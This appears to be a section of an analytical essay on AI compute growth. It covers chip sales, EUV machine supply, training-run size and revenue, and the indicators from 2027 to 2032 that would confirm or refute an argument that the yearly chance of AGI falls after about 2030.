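Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Signs of further slowing since 2024 are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter ending in July. Sales of Google's chips did not slow. The computing power of those Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third,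 according to Epoch AI.

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023, but 2023 was an unusual year. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly sales rose from about 90,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to about 530,000 a year later, as Nvidia's H100 went on sale and companies rushed to respond to ChatGPT. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019, so the present rate looks more like a return to normal than the start of a decline. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x) is higher mainly because it starts in 2022 and includes the surge. Epoch AI described this estimate as growth in total capacity but fitted it to quarterly sales, so it is directly comparable with the 2.5x.

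Epoch AI estimates these sales from company revenue, chip prices and analysts' reports. It uses the manufacturer's peak figure for each chip's speed. The estimates for most individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. An error distorts the growth rate only if it changes from year to year.

Suppose each yearly sales total has a 90% interval of ±20%, about what Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's H100 sales in late 2023. True growth of 1.5x could then be measured as anything from 1.2x to 1.9x. One year of sales data would be just enough to distinguish a drop to 1.5x growth from continued growth at 2.5x, but it would take two years to distinguish that drop from a taper in which sales still grew 2x.

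Growth in computing power at single sites may have sped up. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 2019 to 2025, found that the computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or 2.5x a year. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI fitted that trend to only ten record-holders, whose capacity it mostly estimated from satellite images, permits and company statements. When it randomly varied these estimates 1,000 times to allow for errors, 90% of the results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. That range includes the older rate of 2.5x, so the apparent acceleration could be noise.

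Growth in the size of the largest AI data center will probably pause in 2027. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of the year. It then expects a site in Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, although its fitted trend line would reach roughly 5 million by then. A year without a new record would therefore reflect construction schedules and would not be a sign that the scaling window is closing.

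Counting only raw calculations may also understate how much useful compute is being added. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6x. It combined its sales data with an index it designed to count a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its speed. If raw growth fell to 1.5x and the extra gain continued, agent capacity would still grow about 2.7x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth in agent capacity would fall by a little over a third, while growth in raw compute would fall by more than half. But the estimate covers a single year, and engineers can't keep removing the same bottleneck.

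It is hardest to tell whether growth in training compute has slowed. Epoch AI still estimates that training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of 2026. In 2026, however, the largest run Epoch AI listed was still Grok 4, from July 2025, which used a fifth as much. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

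None of this counts against the scaling-window argument, which doesn't predict a shortage severe enough to slow growth until about 2028.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2032

The next table compares a sudden slowdown with a gradual one. In the first, growth in chip output drops from 2.5x to 1.5x a year at the start of 2030, when the supply of EUV machines would become a limit for AI. In the second, growth falls by the same percentage each year for ten years, starting in 2028. An asterisk marks a threshold proposed here, which no proponent of the argument has published.

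| Quantity and premise | Late 2026 | Sudden slowdown | Taper | What would refute the premise | Answer by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each year (premise 2) | Growing 2.5x a year | 1.5x from 2030 | 2.0x in 2030, 1.8x in 2032 | 2.5x in both 2030 and 2031, without AGI* | Early 2032 |
| EUV machines delivered and ordered (premise 2) | About 65 in 2026, 85 planned for 2027 | 100–110 a year by 2030 | About 190 in 2030 | Over 300 a year in 2029 and 2030* | End of 2028, from orders |
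| Largest training run (premise 2) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2031 | 10³⁰ by the end of 2031 | 4 × 10³⁰ by the end of 2031, without AGI* | 2032, if developers disclose it |
| Frontier AI revenue (premise 4) | About $100 billion a year | Under $1 trillion in late 2029, if money is the limit | $1–3 trillion in late 2029 | Over $3 trillion in late 2029 without AGI, then chip sales still growing 2.5x* | Early 2032 |
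| Algorithmic gain at fixed compute (premise 3) | About 3x a year, possibly 10x | 1.6x | 2.1x | Still 3x or more three years after compute slows* | 2033 |
| Time horizon and capability index (premise 1) | Doubling every 3.6 months; 14 points a year | Every 8 months; 6 points a year | Every 5.5 months; 9 points a year | No slowdown three years after compute slows, with algorithmic gains no faster* | 2033 |

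The last two rows assume that progress slows in proportion to growth in chip output, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. Their figures for a taper use the rate of compute growth in 2032. The capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best models' scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

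Orders for EUV machines should be the earliest evidence, because ASML and its suppliers have to plan years ahead. For chip output to keep growing 2.5x a year through 2030, factories would need about 1,200 machines by the end of that year. ASML's present plans would bring the total to about 535 by the end of 2028, so it would have to deliver about 330 a year in 2029 and 2030. If, by the end of 2028, ASML has no plans to deliver close to that many, premise 2 will look fairly safe, unless engineers have found a way to make the same chips with far fewer exposures.

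Observers can't tell a sudden slowdown from a taper by the size of the largest training run. Both lead to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP by the end of 2031, because the taper starts earlier but is milder. Growth in training compute could also slow in 2027 or 2028, even with plenty of chips, because training runs will be close to their maximum useful length. According to Epoch AI, longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and the 90% interval for reaching the maximum length is 2025 to 2029. Developers might respond by using more chips per run, in which case growth wouldn't slow.

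Revenue is a weaker test than the others. It will reach about $800 billion by late 2029 if it doubles every year, or about $2.7 trillion if it triples. Low revenue would support the version of the argument in which money runs out, and high revenue would refute it. But high revenue would not refute the version in which EUV machines run out unless chip output also kept growing. The threshold in the table therefore combines revenue and chip output.

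To measure algorithmic gains at fixed compute, researchers could choose a training budget, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and record each year what the best model trained within it can do. Openly available models would suit this best, because their developers more often disclose how much compute they used. Researchers should repeat the test at a much larger budget, since some methods help more at scale. They should also exclude models trained on the answers of bigger models, because the budget doesn't count the compute used to train the bigger models.

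### If compute slows and AI doesn't

The most informative outcome would be for growth in compute to halve while AI kept improving as fast as before. Halving is measured in orders of magnitude per year, so chip output would grow about 1.6x a year instead of 2.5x. A slowdown in compute should affect AI progress within one to three years. If compute growth slowed in 2030 and AI were still improving at its 2026 rate in 2033, the argument would have failed.

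Measuring algorithmic efficiency would then help show which premise was wrong. Suppose growth in training compute had halved from 4x to 2x a year. Algorithms would have to improve 6x a year, instead of 3x, to keep effective compute growing 12x. If researchers measured a gain of about 6x, premise 3 would be false. If AI had done most of the research behind that gain, premise 4 would be false too. If researchers still measured 3x, growth in effective compute would have slowed without slowing AI progress, which would contradict premise 1.

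But the best current measure of progress, METR's time horizon, may no longer work by then. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach about 200 working years by the start of 2031. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about two working years, and METR could hardly pay people to spend that long on each task. Benchmarks also saturate quickly. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. 80,000 Hours reports that AI had saturated it by September 2026.

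Tests on real work should stay useful for longer. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Repeating a test like this every year would show whether progress on ordinary jobs slowed after growth in compute did, though each employer's standard is partly a matter of judgement.

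Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposed a set of broader signs in early 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, which includes physical work and is a higher bar than the one used here. If AGI were only a few years away, he expected to see major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. They included:

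- rapidly growing spending on data centres
- a larger model that was clearly better at many things at once
- reasoning that worked on questions without a clear right answer
- agents that many people trusted with tasks lasting several hours
- at least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, preferably including a way for AI to keep learning on the job.

By late 2026, several of these had happened. Spending had grown even faster than analysts expected, Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of trend on a range of benchmarks, and many software engineers relied on agents. But AI still couldn't keep learning from experience as an employee does, and Epoch AI's test suggests that it remained unreliable at ordinary office work. Overall, this is closer to Newman's fast scenario than to his slow one, in which agents mostly disappoint until well past 2030.

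These signs are mainly evidence about how likely AGI is before 2030, not about whether the yearly chance falls afterwards. They would matter more to the argument if some were still missing when compute growth slowed. Suppose that in 2032, with compute growing only 1.5x a year, developers found a way for AI to learn on the job. Each further tenfold increase in compute would then be more likely to be enough for AGI, and the yearly chance might not fall.

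Comparing countries could provide an earlier, rougher test. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Chinese developers kept pace with American ones for several years on much less compute, that would suggest better methods can make up for a shortage. But Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies discovered with more compute, and in a worldwide chip shortage no developer would have a rival with more compute to copy from.

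### If compute doesn't slow

Conversely, if total compute were still growing 3x a year in 2032, that would directly contradict premise 2, but it is hard to see how this could happen without AGI. On Europe 2031's forecast, the total would be about 460 gigawatts by 2032. For computing power to triple during 2032, with chips 30% more efficient, companies would have to add about 600 gigawatts that year, three times the maximum that Dylan Patel calculated the world's EUV machines could support in 2030.

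An expansion of that size would probably need AI that could design chip-making equipment or run factories, and such AI might well be AGI. Premise 2 would be refuted only if compute grew that fast before AGI arrived.

Growth of about 2x a year in 2032 is a more likely way for the argument to be partly wrong. That is a little over a third less than 3x, measured in orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, the yearly chance of AGI would fall by about the same fraction, provided each order of magnitude was no more likely to be enough for AGI than before. The argument would then be right that the yearly chance falls, but "this decade or bust" would be a serious exaggeration.

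### Events that would look like a confirmation

Growth in compute or AI progress could slow around 2030 for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as war or a deliberate pause. Newman left both out of his slow scenario because of this. Anyone who saw slow growth and no AGI in such a case could mistakenly conclude that developers had reached the limits the argument describes.

**War over Taiwan.** In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. Developers could continue for a while with the chips they had, and a war might lead governments to invest far more in AI. New factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years. In that case, chip output would collapse and then recover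 quickly, whereas the argument predicts lasting slow growth.

Prices would help show whether a slowdown came from weak demand, as in a recession, or from scarce supply. If EUV machines were the limit, customers would still be competing for chips, chip rents would stay high, and ASML would have more orders than it could fill. In a recession, rents would fall and customers would cancel orders. So far the evidence suggests scarce supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

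But investors could cause a recession themselves if AI revenue disappointed them and they stopped paying for data centres. The same article cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. A recession caused by a fall in AI investment would support Nesov's 2025 version of the argument, in which funding runs out, but only if AI revenue slowed before the rest of the economy did, and not because of a crisis that began elsewhere.

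Governments could slow AI progress by blocking power plants and data centres, or by limiting how much compute developers use for training. A limit on training might leave chip sales growing, because companies would still need chips to serve customers. If AI progress slowed while the compute stock kept growing rapidly, that would therefore suggest that policy was responsible. The effects of limits on construction would be harder to distinguish from those of an electricity shortage, since slow permits are already one reason electricity might run short. If the United States and China agreed to delay superintelligence, as *AI 2040* recommends, most of the tests would stop being informative. The yearly chance of AGI would fall, but nobody would learn how far it would have fallen without the agreement.

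If developers stopped releasing their best models, public benchmark scores and perhaps revenue would level off while progress continued inside the companies. Public models are already an incomplete guide to progress. In September 2026, OpenAI credited its best internal model with solving more than 100 open mathematical problems. Newman thought the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, might not be visible outside the leading companies. Secrecy could even hide AGI for a time, and outsiders would go on counting each year as a failure to reach it.

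Outsiders could still see a company buying chips and electricity. If those purchases kept multiplying while its public models did not improve, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that it was withholding better ones. To find out, evaluators would need the kind of access METR had at Anthropic and permission to publish more of their findings.
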